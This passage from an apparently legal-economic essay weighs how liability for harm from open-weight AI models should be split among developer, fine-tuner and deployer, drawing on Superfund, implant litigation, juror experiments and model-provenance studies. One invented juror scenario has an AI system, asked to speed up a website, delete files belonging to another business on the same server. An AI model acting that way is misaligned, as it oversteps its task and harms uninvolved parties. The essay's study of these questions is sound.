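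Sussman (2019) called the paper's execution careful in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides. But he overstates the ruling when he says that a parent company is not liable for a subsidiary's environmental bill, because a parent that runs the plant itself is still liable.

The study is good evidence that a company spends more on prevention when it may have to pay for harm caused by a poorer one. But a parent chooses its subsidiary's directors and approves its spending, whereas developer A cannot tell fine-tuner B what to do. The finding therefore supports the ARCH Act's refusal to exempt a deployment business that a developer controls, but it gives much weaker support to making A pay for harm caused by B.

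### When states cut back joint and several liability

Most American states have cut back joint and several liability in at least some cases. In *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012) found that death rates for many types of accident fell after states made this change. Deaths should have risen if making one solvent party pay the whole loss encourages care.

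Their explanation is that the old rule, joint and several liability, gave rich defendants little reason to bring poor ones into court. Suppose the outsider sues A and C for its $10 million, and B, which has only $1 million, is equally at fault. Under the old rule, A and C each pay $5 million. Bringing B into the case cuts this only to $4.5 million each, because B can pay only $1 million. Under several liability, proving that B was a third to blame cuts A's share from $5 million to $3.33 million, whether or not B can pay. If building the case against B costs A $1 million, A will do it only under several liability.

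B then has a reason to be careful, because it could lose everything it has in a lawsuit. But this arrangement leaves the outsider with $7.67 million instead of the full $10 million it would have collected under joint and several liability.

The effect is strongest when precautions take little money or effort. B would still not take its $0.3 million precaution, but under negligence it would take one that cost $0.1 million. Many everyday accidents have precautions that take little effort, such as driving more slowly.

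Another possible explanation is that cutting back the rule removed Kornhauser and Revesz's domino effect, in which a partner's insolvency leaves a firm with no reason to take care.

The change in the law may not have caused all of the fall in deaths. Many legislatures passed it alongside other limits on lawsuits, such as caps on damages, while cars and medical care were also improving. Studies of medical care help to separate the effects of these reforms, because hospital records show what happened to individual patients. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes work by Iizuka on US hospital discharges from 1994 to 2007. He found fewer preventable complications in states that had cut back joint and several liability, but more in states that had capped punitive damages or let courts take account of compensation the victim had received from elsewhere.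 Using birth records from 1989 to 2001, Currie and MacLeod had also found fewer complications in childbirth after states cut back the rule.

These results are consistent if care depends on whether the person who can prevent the harm expects to pay for it. Capping punitive damages lowers what a careless doctor might owe, while cutting back joint and several liability makes it harder for the doctor to leave the hospital to pay. This is a reason not to let C leave A to pay when C could have blocked the agent's access to outside networks, although a right of contribution based on fault would also solve that problem if C can pay.

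### From chemical plants to AI models

Carvell and colleagues' explanation depends on being able to find the poor defendant. A can bring B into court if B is a registered company with a licence agreement, but not if B is an anonymous account that uploaded a modified model. In states that let a jury assign part of the fault to someone who is not in court, several liability would let A pay less by blaming the anonymous account, which would have no more reason to take care than before.

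A similar limit applies to the Bestfoods evidence. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, which discusses accidents in buildings, notes that economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party is better placed to monitor and control the others, as a main contractor is with its subcontractors. Where the parties act independently, it may be better for each to pay only its share of the damages. A developer resembles the main contractor only while it hosts the model itself.

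The finding that poorer firms respond less to liability probably carries over to AI, since it appears in both the spill data and the subsidiaries' releases. The effect may be stronger for AI, because a chemical plant needs land and equipment, which a court can seize, whereas B needs only a downloaded model and a few hours of rented computing power.

Testing any of this for AI would be difficult. Researchers can count pollution before and after a law changes because chemical firms must report large spills and factories must report their yearly releases of each listed chemical. Even these records are imperfect. Alberini and Austin found signs that states with strict liability differed from others in how readily people reported spills of acids and chlorine. AI incident lists rely heavily on news reports, which miss harm that nobody traces to a model, and a new liability law could change how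 much firms disclose.

Akey and Appel could also compare plants because a plant stays in one place, and the law of that place determines its parent company's liability. If Colorado made developers strictly liable and Utah did not, A would still train one model for both states. Any extra care it took because of Colorado's law would protect people in Utah too, so comparing the two states might show no difference even if the law had worked.

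None of these studies covers a product that anyone can copy. When liability leads a chemical company to fix a leaking tank, the leak stops, and the change can appear in the next year's figures. If A finds a way to make refusals harder to remove, it can use that method in its next model, but the copies people have already downloaded won't change.

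## Field data on investment and cost

Liability has costs even when it makes firms more careful. Lawyers and consultants charge for working out who owes what, and some firms give up a useful line of business to avoid lawsuits. The best figures on legal bills come from Superfund, and the best evidence on lost investment comes from medical implants.

### The cost of deciding who pays

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, measured what they called transaction costs, the money companies spend on assigning liability instead of on cleanup. At a polluted site, companies pay to find other responsible parties, bargain with them over each party's share, dispute EPA's choice of remedy and sue insurers for reimbursement.

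*Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) studied insurers and very large industrial firms. *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt, 1993) surveyed 108 smaller firms.

| Who spent the money | Years | Share spent on transaction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Four insurers | 1986–89 | 88% |
| Five firms with revenue above $20 billion | 1984–89 | 19% |
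| Firms with revenue of $1 billion to $20 billion | 1981–91 | 19% |
| Firms with revenue of $100 million to $1 billion | 1981–91 | 15% |
| Firms with revenue below $100 million | 1981–91 | 60% |

The insurers' figure includes claims still open in 1989, which they might later have paid. For closed claims alone, the figure was 69 percent.

Small firms spent a large share of their money on transaction costs mainly because they had sent little waste. Once Dixon and colleagues accounted for each firm's share of the waste, firm size mattered little. Some legal work costs much the same whether a firm owes $50,000 or $5 million, so a minor contributor can easily spend more on lawyers than on cleanup. Transaction costs averaged 60 percent of small firms' spending, which is equivalent to $1.50 for every dollar spent on the site.

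The survey overrepresented firms with large shares of the waste. After correcting for this, Dixon and colleagues estimated that transaction costs were 32 percent of all private firms' spending at the 18 sites, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. In *Fixing Superfund*, Dixon (1994) included insurers and estimated that transaction costs were 36 percent of the $11.3 billion the private sector had spent through 1991, or about $4 billion.

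These figures describe the programme's early years, when disputes preceded cleanup. Transaction costs were 51 percent of spending before the first full investigation of a site and 20 percent once cleanup had begun. Dixon expected the final share to be between 23 and 31 percent. Legal Planet's *Toxic Chemicals (3)* (2010) reports that transaction costs appear to have fallen substantially since then. EPA has already negotiated settlements in most of the Superfund cases it now files in court, and insurers bear most of the remaining transaction costs.

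RAND measured the system's cost, but every site was under the same federal law, so the figures cannot show how much of that cost came from joint and several liability. Companies would still have argued over their shares under several liability, and the government would have had to pursue each of them. The spending also led companies connected to the sites to carry out most of the cleanups.

If A, B and C spent in the same proportion as the firms at RAND's sites, dividing the outsider's $10 million loss would cost them another $4.7 million. They might spend less if the model were hosted, because its use would be logged, whereas many Superfund disputes concerned waste that companies had dumped decades earlier and barely recorded. But if the weights were published, A would have to find B before claiming contribution, and searching for missing parties was one of the main costs at Superfund sites.

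### Old industrial land

Superfund makes the current owner of a polluted site liable, so a company looking for land to build on may choose farmland over an old factory site. Chang and Sigman, in *The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields*, show that cutting the price to cover the buyer's expected bill may not be enough to save the sale, because the sale can add a defendant. Economists used to doubt that liability would stop many sales, because sellers could compensate buyers with a lower price.

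Suppose a company with $2 million in assets owns land that will cost $5 million to clean up. If it keeps the land, the government can collect at most $2 million. If it sells to a company with $20 million, the government can collect the full $5 million. The sale therefore costs the two companies $3 million in total, and changing the price only changes how they split that cost. If the land is worth only $1 million more to the buyer than to the seller, they won't make the sale and the land stays idle.

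Hilary Sigman later tested the effect using panel data on American cities. Where states imposed joint and several liability, industrial land in central cities was cheaper and more of it stood vacant. Strict liability alone had no measurable effect on price or vacancy. This is one of the few field studies that separate the two rules, but few states had one without the other, so the comparison probably rests on a small group of states. States with many derelict sites may also have chosen different laws from other states.

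The sale problem could arise in AI when a rich company wants to build on a small firm's model. If C had $500 million in assets, licensing B's model would expose those assets to claims from anyone the model harmed. C might train its own version instead, which, unlike leaving land idle, would at least let it decide which refusals to keep.

### Small firms in dangerous trades

Some harms, such as cancer from a workplace chemical, appear decades after exposure. That gives large firms another reason to hand dangerous work to small ones, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* by studying how small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a related book chapter, they link the changes in liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered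 risky industries.

Such data can show that the number of small firms grew more where hazards were greater, but not that large firms had shifted work to them. Federal workplace safety regulation also began in 1970 and burdened the same industries most. Alberini and Austin, who could use state laws that changed at different times, found little growth in the number of small plants.

A 2001 Texas law worked in the opposite direction. It required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. *Risky business*, from the American Economic Association, describes Judson Boomhower's comparison of how large and small drillers responded. About 6 percent of producers left the business almost immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records than the firms that stayed. The largest producers pumped as much as before. This suggests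 that some small drillers had been in business only because they could leave others to pay for their accidents. An insurance requirement might remove a firm like B in the same way, if the state could find the firm.

### The jaw implants

A base-model developer sells a general-purpose input to thousands of customers. None of these cases involves a supplier like that, but polymer makers in the 1980s were in a similar position. Companies such as DuPont sold plastics to car makers, electrical firms and textile mills, and sold tiny amounts to the makers of medical implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes what happened when one of those implants failed.

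Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the company's product in 1983, and oral surgeons across the country adopted it. Several years later they found that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy.

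Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. They filed 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states on behalf of 1,605 recipients and their spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. It had told device makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they must rely on their own medical judgment. It had also often sent them the scientific literature on adverse reactions. The component parts doctrine already protected suppliers in this position. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but doing so took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

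Makers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants, and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. By then many suppliers had stopped selling to implant makers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In a January 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told its customers that it would phase out such sales within about a year because of the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with these makers. It would still supply materials for temporary implants, but only under a contract that managed the risk.

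In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because of lawsuits. Many of the others demanded that customers indemnify them and prove they had the insurance and assets to do so. Suppliers had little to gain from selling to implant makers, because implants brought in only about 0.005 percent of what the polymers used in them earned elsewhere.

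### What happened to new implants

Galasso and Luo measured the effect by comparing patent counts for implant technologies and other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, because doctors and patients might have lost faith in those products, and asked whether the lawsuits had also affected unrelated implants such as heart valves and artificial hips.

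Implant patents fell 36 percent relative to patents on other devices. The two groups had moved together until 1990, and the gap then widened each year as more suppliers left. Applications to the FDA for approval of the highest-risk implants fell by about half. The decline affected firms of every size, though it was smaller for the six largest patent holders, possibly because they could offer suppliers better insurance. DuPont and other chemical companies patented as many new polymers as before.

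The loss of materials is the most likely main cause of the decline, rather than falling demand or implant makers' own fear of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones, which sold in the same US market under the same product liability law but could more easily buy from suppliers with few American assets. American firms' implant patents fell significantly more. The number of implant operations also did not fall relative to other procedures, which is evidence against a fall in demand.

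Galasso and Luo estimate the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. Their calculation covers only four types of implant and does not fully subtract the injuries those devices would have caused, so it shows only that the loss could have been large.

Other research by the same economists has found that liability can encourage innovation. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports their finding that states that limited doctors' malpractice liability had 14 percent fewer medical-device patents. One likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that make accidents less likely. The economists' later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits against device makers reduced the number of new products in the category concerned, but not in others, and seemed to push firms towards safer designs.

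The difference probably comes from what the defendant can do about the danger. A device maker can redesign a device that hurts people, but DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implant, so the only way to reduce its legal risk was to stop selling the material.

### The 1998 shield

In 1992 and 1994, senators blocked bills that would have set broader limits on product liability, and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which passed in 1998, was much narrower. It exempts companies that supply raw materials and bulk components for implants, as long as they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material is not defective.

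The Act's main practical benefit is that suppliers can ask a court to dismiss them from a case early, whereas DuPont spent a decade defending itself under doctrines that already favoured it. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all of them.

Implant patenting caught up with other devices four or five years after the Act. It did not then exceed them, which suggests that firms had lost inventions and not merely postponed them. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because manufacturers had also spent those years finding substitute materials and offering suppliers better indemnities. The trade publication Clinica reported only a modest improvement in supplies in the year after the Act passed (*New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers*).

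### Is a base model like a polymer?

Galasso and Luo name AI as a natural setting for the same problem, because a few large firms supply a general-purpose input to many small ones that may go bankrupt. DuPont earned five cents on an implant, and A earns nothing on B's copy of its model. If B goes bankrupt and the outsider sues A, A has even less reason than DuPont had to stay in the business.

But A shaped the model that caused the harm. DuPont sold the same polymer for jaw implants as for cars, and it did not test the implant. A chose its model's training data, and before release it could have tested the model's refusals or kept the model behind an interface. Liability could give A a reason to take these precautions, whereas it could do little to DuPont except make it stop supplying implant makers. This strengthens the case for holding developers liable and makes a complete exemption like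 the one for polymer makers hard to justify.

Despite this difference, A is no less likely to withdraw. Its precaution prevents only some accidents, and if A must also pay for the rest, it is in nearly the same position as DuPont. The comparison therefore supports making A liable for harm that better training or testing would have prevented, and counts against making it pay for everything B and C do.

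A law modelled on the 1998 Act would try to draw that line, but it would be harder to apply to a model. A laboratory can check whether a batch of polymer meets its specification, so a judge can dismiss the supplier early. With a model, A and the outsider would be arguing about whether easily removed refusals make it defective. Under such a law, a judge could quickly dismiss a claim against A about C's network settings, but a claim about the refusals might take as long as DuPont's cases did.

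Withdrawal would also do less immediate damage in AI. When polymer suppliers left, implant makers had to stockpile what they could still buy, and some diverted money from research to finding substitutes. If A stops publishing models, everyone keeps the ones it has already published and loses only newer versions. American fine-tuners could also download models from developers abroad, much as foreign implant makers bought polymer from suppliers that US plaintiffs had difficulty suing. That would protect innovation, but the outsider might never be able to enforce its claim against a foreign developer.

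### Insurers

Insurers can also withdraw. By 1987 the market for pollution liability insurance had collapsed, according to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* (1987), and regulators had abandoned work on rules that would have made waste producers prove they could pay for damage. A mid-1980s dispute in Minnesota is closer to the AI proposals because it concerned private injuries, which federal Superfund liability does not cover. The state had passed its own version of Superfund, with generous rules for people injured by pollution. Insurers said they could not estimate the resulting risk and announced a boycott of the state, and the legislature nearly repealed parts of the law.

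Many insurers added AI exclusions to their policies in 2026, when there was no Superfund-style rule and ordinary negligence and product liability law still applied almost everywhere. Their main worries about AI losses would exist under any rule that compensates victims. A stricter rule would probably make insurers more cautious, but the exclusions so far cannot show by how much.

Disputes with insurers could add to the cost of deciding who pays. At Superfund sites, about a third of the firms that had spent more than $1,000 paid for such disputes, mostly over whether general business policies covered old pollution. Only 12 percent received any money. Companies whose policies neither include nor exclude AI could have the same argument after an accident.

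The evidence on AI developers is weaker. Technology companies objected to Colorado's liability clause while they were lobbying against the bill, when they had nothing to lose by exaggerating. DuPont's letter is stronger evidence because the company gave up sales. Comparable evidence for AI would be a developer that withheld a model, or moved it behind an interface, because of liability rather than competition or safety, but companies seldom give a single reason for such decisions.

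Insurers' retreat most directly threatens proposals that combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, such as Trout's. If insurers will not sell the cover, a developer cannot lawfully release its model, however carefully tested, and legislators must either suspend the requirement or provide the insurance themselves.

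## Experiments with jurors, defendants and managers

An experimenter, unlike a legislature, can assign liability rules at random, which removes the main difficulty with the field studies. But the participants are usually students or paid volunteers with little at stake, and none of the experiments below involved a developer choosing precautions.

### The mock jurors

When several parties are at fault, an American jury typically gives each a percentage, and the judge converts the percentages into money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research, and had each of them judge two of four invented lawsuits. In each case the victim had lost $100,000:

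- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools and shares the recordings, and a scammer plays one to her husband to extract a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan, ignores its advice to see a doctor first, and adds a weekly fast that a friend suggested.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for other users.
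- **Data loss:** an AI system asked to speed up a restaurant's website deletes files belonging to a shop that shares the server.

The victim sues the person who used the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. In the first two cases, there is no evidence that the company's system caused the harm.

Participants answered in three rounds. In the first, they divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last round, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed. Each participant learned a randomly assigned set of legal rules.

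### Where the AI's share of the blame went

About 36 percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so more often when the AI had done the damage itself. The AI received some fault in 40 percent of answers about the manuscript and 37 percent of answers about the deleted files, compared with 16 and 10 percent in the other two cases. One participant assigned 65 percent of the fault to the system that deleted the files and saw no reason to blame its maker separately, because the maker "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

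In the second round, participants had to reassign the AI's share of the blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when part of that share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. In the manuscript case, three participants gave the same first answer, assigning 10 percent of the blame to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. The table shows their second answers and what the author would recover if the editor had no money. Under the threshold rule, which some states use, a defendant can owe the whole award only if its own share of the fault is at least 51 percent.

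| Second answer (author / company / editor) | Several liability | 51% threshold | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35: the company takes all of the AI's share | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41: everyone's share grows in proportion | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45: the author and editor take more | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under several liability, the victim loses $1,000 for every point of fault that moves from the company to a penniless user. Under joint and several liability, the victim loses money only when points move to the victim. The threshold rule can magnify a small shift. The first two jurors differ by 8 points on the company's share, and that difference lowers the author's award by $43,000.

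Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 percent) moved some of its share to the victim or the user. But this count includes every answer that didn't move the AI's whole share to the company, even the second juror's, which treated the share as the California court treated the bankrupt doctor's share in *Paradise Valley*. A fairer measure counts only the answers that gave the victim or the user more than proportional scaling would, and 26 of 95 (27 percent) did. Some of those may be ordinary second thoughts, but nobody answered a second time with the AI still on the form, so we can't tell how many.

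When the wrongdoer is an employee, courts can already prevent this kind of leakage by adding the employee's share of fault to the employer's. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The combined 64 percent passed the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. A court cannot do the same with an AI system's share, because real verdict forms never list the system. Even under California's AB 316, a juror may think the AI acted on its own and lower the company's percentage without saying so.

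Participants were good at ranking the parties by fault, but the exact percentages they assigned are also less reliable than they look. When they described one party's conduct as worse (for example, it had caused the harm and could have prevented it), they gave that party at least as much fault as the other in 84 percent of pairs, compared with 58 percent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when they described two parties' conduct identically, the shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37 percent of pairs, compared with 27 percent at random. Under several liability, such as Colorado's division by relative fault, these uncertain percentages directly determine how much the victim can collect from each defendant, while under joint and several liability they mainly determine how the defendants divide the payment among themselves afterwards.

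### Liability cliffs

A liability cliff is a percentage of fault at which the amount a party recovers or owes changes abruptly. The best-known cliffs affect victims. In some states, a victim who is 49 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $51,000, but one who is 50 percent at fault recovers nothing. Joint and several liability creates a cliff for defendants, because one who is only 1 percent at fault can owe all the damages awarded.

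Cliffs might lead jurors to adjust their findings. A juror who wants the victim paid could invent a little fault for a rich company so that it owes everything. Nguyen and colleagues tested four rules and measured how much more often participants ended on the side of the cliff that favours the victim than did participants who had learned rules without cliffs.

| Rule | Where the money jumps | Increase in answers favouring the victim | 95% confidence interval |
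|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Defendant at 1% | 0.6 points | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| Joint and several above a threshold | Defendant at 51% | 6.8 points | −1.3 to 14.9 |
| Contributory negligence | Victim at 1% | 2.2 points | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| 50 percent bar | Victim at 50% | 4.7 points | −3.0 to 12.5 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant on its own. Pooled, they come to 3.9 points, which just is.

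The first row is the relevant one for a Superfund-style rule. Participants who learned about joint and several liability gave 68 usable answers, and in 58 of them the company had no fault after the second round. Only two then raised its share, both to 10 percent. One explained that the company could have trained its system to ask about existing health conditions.

This is reassuring, but participants had little reason to blame the company just to get the victim more money. They did not know whether the user could pay, and the calculator's total for the victim assumed that both defendants could, so adding the company often left the total unchanged. Real jurors can usually guess which defendant has money. They also decide as a group after hearing lawyers argue, whereas these participants worked alone, held at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a reading test that led many others to give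 up.

The few participants who crossed a cliff did not mention the rule in their explanations. One raised the company's share from 10 percent to 51 after assuming, with no support in the facts, that the company had told the editor the manuscript would be safe. Another cut the victim's share from 50 percent to 49 but repeated their earlier reasoning almost word for word. Nguyen and colleagues interpret these explanations as rationalizations of changes made for other reasons. However, they had also promised a bonus for the most persuasive explanations, which gave participants a reason to argue from the facts.

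Evidence from real trials suggests that cliffs do have some effect. A 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 percent of the fault in states where doing so would bar recovery. The states may differ in other ways, and this cliff affects the victim, so a juror can see that one more point of fault leaves an injured person with nothing.

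### The proposed exception

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow change to the law. If two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause a single indivisible harm, they should be jointly and severally liable, even in states that otherwise use several liability.

They argue mainly that users, who absorb part of the AI's blame, usually have less money than the company, so several liability would leave the victim without full compensation. The exception would not help in the 23 answers where the blame shifted from the AI went only to the victim. They also argue that jurors are unlikely to abuse the rule by inventing fault for innocent companies. They cite as precedents the EU's new directive and the laws of Nevada and Oregon, which use several liability for most negligence cases but keep joint and several liability for certain pollution cases.

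Unlike Superfund liability, the exception would apply only to careless parties. It would also leave the division of liability between developer and deployer to their contracts, on the theory that both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. That theory doesn't cover models that deployers download for free, without any negotiation.

The experiment supports the claim that the exception would rarely distort verdicts. It provides no evidence about the further claim that stronger safety incentives would justify slower deployment by small firms, because no participant had to pay for precautions.

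### Students choosing precautions

In *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) made participants pay for precautions. They put 240 students at the University of Strasbourg in pairs, one richer than the other, and had them play 20 rounds. In each round, both students secretly chose an investment from 0 to 23, which lowered their own earnings and a harm they shared. The instructions used neutral words and did not mention accidents.

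If the two investments are x and y, the harm is 500·e^(−0.1(x + y)), and a student who invests x earns 100 − 10·e^(0.1x). Each student owed half the harm, up to the value of their assets. Under joint and several liability, the richer student also covered the poorer one's shortfall. The best overall result requires both to invest about 13.

| Assets (richer / poorer) | Rule | Richer student invests (predicted) | Poorer student invests (predicted) | Harm | Social welfare |
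|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 / 20 | Joint and several | 15.9 (19.6) | 3.1 (0) | 104 | 162 |
| 120 / 20 | Several | 15.5 (16.1) | 0.9 (0) | 108 | 171 |
| 120 / 55 | Joint and several | 13.1 (10.7) | 9.0 (10.7) | 62 | 248 |
| 120 / 55 | Several | 12.6 (10.7) | 7.8 (10.7) | 78 | 236 |
| 80 / 20 | Joint and several | 2.1 (0) | 0.6 (0) | 423 | −149 |
| 80 / 20 | Several | 3.4 (0) | 1.4 (0) | 394 | −123 |

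The first pair of rows resembles a case with a solvent developer and a bankrupt fine-tuner. In theory, the richer student should invest much more under joint and several liability, but the richer students invested about the same under both rules. Their choices also varied about twice as much under joint and several liability. This variation raises the average harm, because investing a given amount below the average adds more harm than investing the same amount above it removes.

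Garcia and colleagues conclude that several liability works better when at least one firm is insolvent, and that joint and several liability works better when both can pay. The second finding is surprising because the two rules should be equivalent when both firms can pay. I would not build a statute on either finding, because there were only 20 students in each role under each condition.

The experiment also did not test the case where theory most favours several liability. Garcia and colleagues calculated that a student with 100 in assets, paired with one who has 20, should invest about 16 under several liability and nothing under joint and several liability. This is Kornhauser and Revesz's domino effect. In the experiment, the richer students had either 80 or 120, never 100.

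### Bargaining with two defendants

Most lawsuits settle, so a liability rule's effect also depends on how it changes bargaining. Kornhauser and Revesz found that joint and several liability can encourage or discourage settlement, depending on how likely the defendants are to win or lose together.

Suppose the outsider sues only A and C for $10 million, each has an even chance of losing, and trials cost nothing. Superfund's settlement rules apply, so if one firm settles, the other can owe whatever part of the $10 million the settlement doesn't cover.

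If A and C always win or lose together, the outsider expects $5 million from a trial and each firm expects to pay $2.5 million. If A settles for $2.5 million, C faces an even chance of owing $7.5 million, or $3.75 million on average. The outsider's expected total rises to $6.25 million, so it wants to settle with A.

If the two outcomes are independent, the outsider collects in full unless both firms win, so it expects $7.5 million from a trial and each firm expects to pay $3.75 million. If A settles for that amount, C expects to pay about $3.1 million. The outsider then expects about $6.9 million in total, so it prefers a trial unless the trial is expensive. Under several liability, one firm's settlement does not change the other's share in either case.

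Dopuch, Ingberman and King (1997), in *An experimental investigation of multi-defendant bargaining*, compared joint and several liability with proportionate (several) liability in a laboratory bargaining game. The article appeared in an accounting journal, and auditors have a particular interest in the question because when a company collapses, its auditor may be the only defendant with money left. A bargaining game can isolate the rule's effect on offers and acceptances, but the sums are small and the game begins after the harm has happened.

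*Incentives to Settle Under Joint and Several Liability* extends the theory to any number of defendants and tests it on Superfund litigation, where real money was at stake. Joint and several liability did not discourage settlements there and may have encouraged them. In AI cases it could do either, depending on how closely the defendants' chances at trial are linked. A and C would win or lose together if the dispute were over whether the agent caused the damage, but their chances would be more independent if the outsider had to prove that each was careless.

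### Managers reading about regulation

Liability could also affect whether businesses use AI at all. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI rules, then asked about their plans for adopting AI, budgets and hiring. Reading about regulation generally lowered the managers' intention to adopt AI, though reading about rules specific to one industry or agency had a smaller effect.

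The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), focuses on the trade-off between adoption and caution. The information that lowered managers' intention to adopt AI also made them rate safety, privacy, bias and transparency as more important. The lower intention to adopt is therefore not necessarily a loss, since a more careful manager may have been right to drop some of the abandoned projects.

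The managers were randomly assigned what to read, so the experiment shows that information about regulation changed their answers, but not what they later did. They also answered about three years before ChatGPT appeared, when the decision to adopt AI was different from what it is now.

Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* lists rules that include a proposed federal law on algorithmic accountability, California's privacy law and the approaches of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration. None of these makes one company pay another's share of a loss. The managers were also deciding whether to use AI in their own businesses, so their answers are better evidence of demand for C's agent than of whether A would publish its weights.

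## Tracing and preventing harm in open-weight chains

The mock jurors knew whom the victim was suing, but after an accident with an open-weight model, the outsider may not know whose model the agent was running. A deployer that licensed a fine-tuned version may not know either. Superfund makes it easier for the government to link a defendant to the harm, since the government only has to find waste of the defendant's type at the site. The nearest equivalent for AI is evidence that the model in C's agent was derived from A's.

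With that evidence, the outsider could sue A. To divide the loss, a court would also need to know what each later modification changed and what A's model could do before anyone modified it. The trial judge in *Burlington Northern* divided the loss roughly, using acreage, years and a margin for error. A court dealing with open weights has one advantage, because published weights do not decay and experts can test A's original model years after the accident. But it is often difficult to show that the model that caused the harm was derived from A's.

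### Family trees on public hubs

Hugging Face, the largest public hub, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). A year earlier, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) drew family trees from the site's records of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's granite-3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants. Five were fine-tuned and the rest were quantised, meaning compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

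The trees rely on uploaders to declare a model's parent, which is optional and which nobody verifies. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30 percent of models on the site have a declared parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share with missing information is smaller than this figure suggests.

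Estimates of how many models have a documentation page also conflict. Horwitz and colleagues reported that over 60 percent of models lack one, while Laufer and colleagues, who downloaded the pages, found that 67 percent of models have one. The second figure is probably better because it is a direct count. But pages further down a family tree are shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, so a page may not explain what the fine-tuner did.

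The chains are usually short. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7 percent of downloads go to models that have been modified two or more times, so in most cases a court would have to trace one or two steps.

### Missing and misleading labels

The outsider can't expect C's product to name A, because licence notices are often missing. Even permissive licences, which allow almost any use, require people who pass the work on to keep the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited 124,278 chains that each ran from a dataset to a model to an application. They found that 95.8 percent of the permissively labelled models lacked the licence text. Even when a model came with both the text and a notice, only 5.75 percent of the applications built on it kept the notice.

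The audit also shows that better evidence lies in an application's code. Jewitt's team linked models to applications by searching public code for each model's name and then checking that the program loaded it. C's code must also load a model from somewhere, and a court can order C to hand over the code and the weights, which would lead to B's version. Tracing that version back to A depends on whether B truthfully declared which model it built on.

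A fine-tuner may have reasons to hide which model it started from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example of a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained it from scratch, to avoid the licence terms. A real dispute of this kind began in July 2025, when an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The analysis reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

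A liability rule would also create the opposite temptation. If A is rich, a deployer whose supplier has no money would benefit from showing that its model came from A. A court should therefore treat a declared parent as a lead to check, even when the declaration seems to harm no one's interests.

### Tests that identify a model's ancestor

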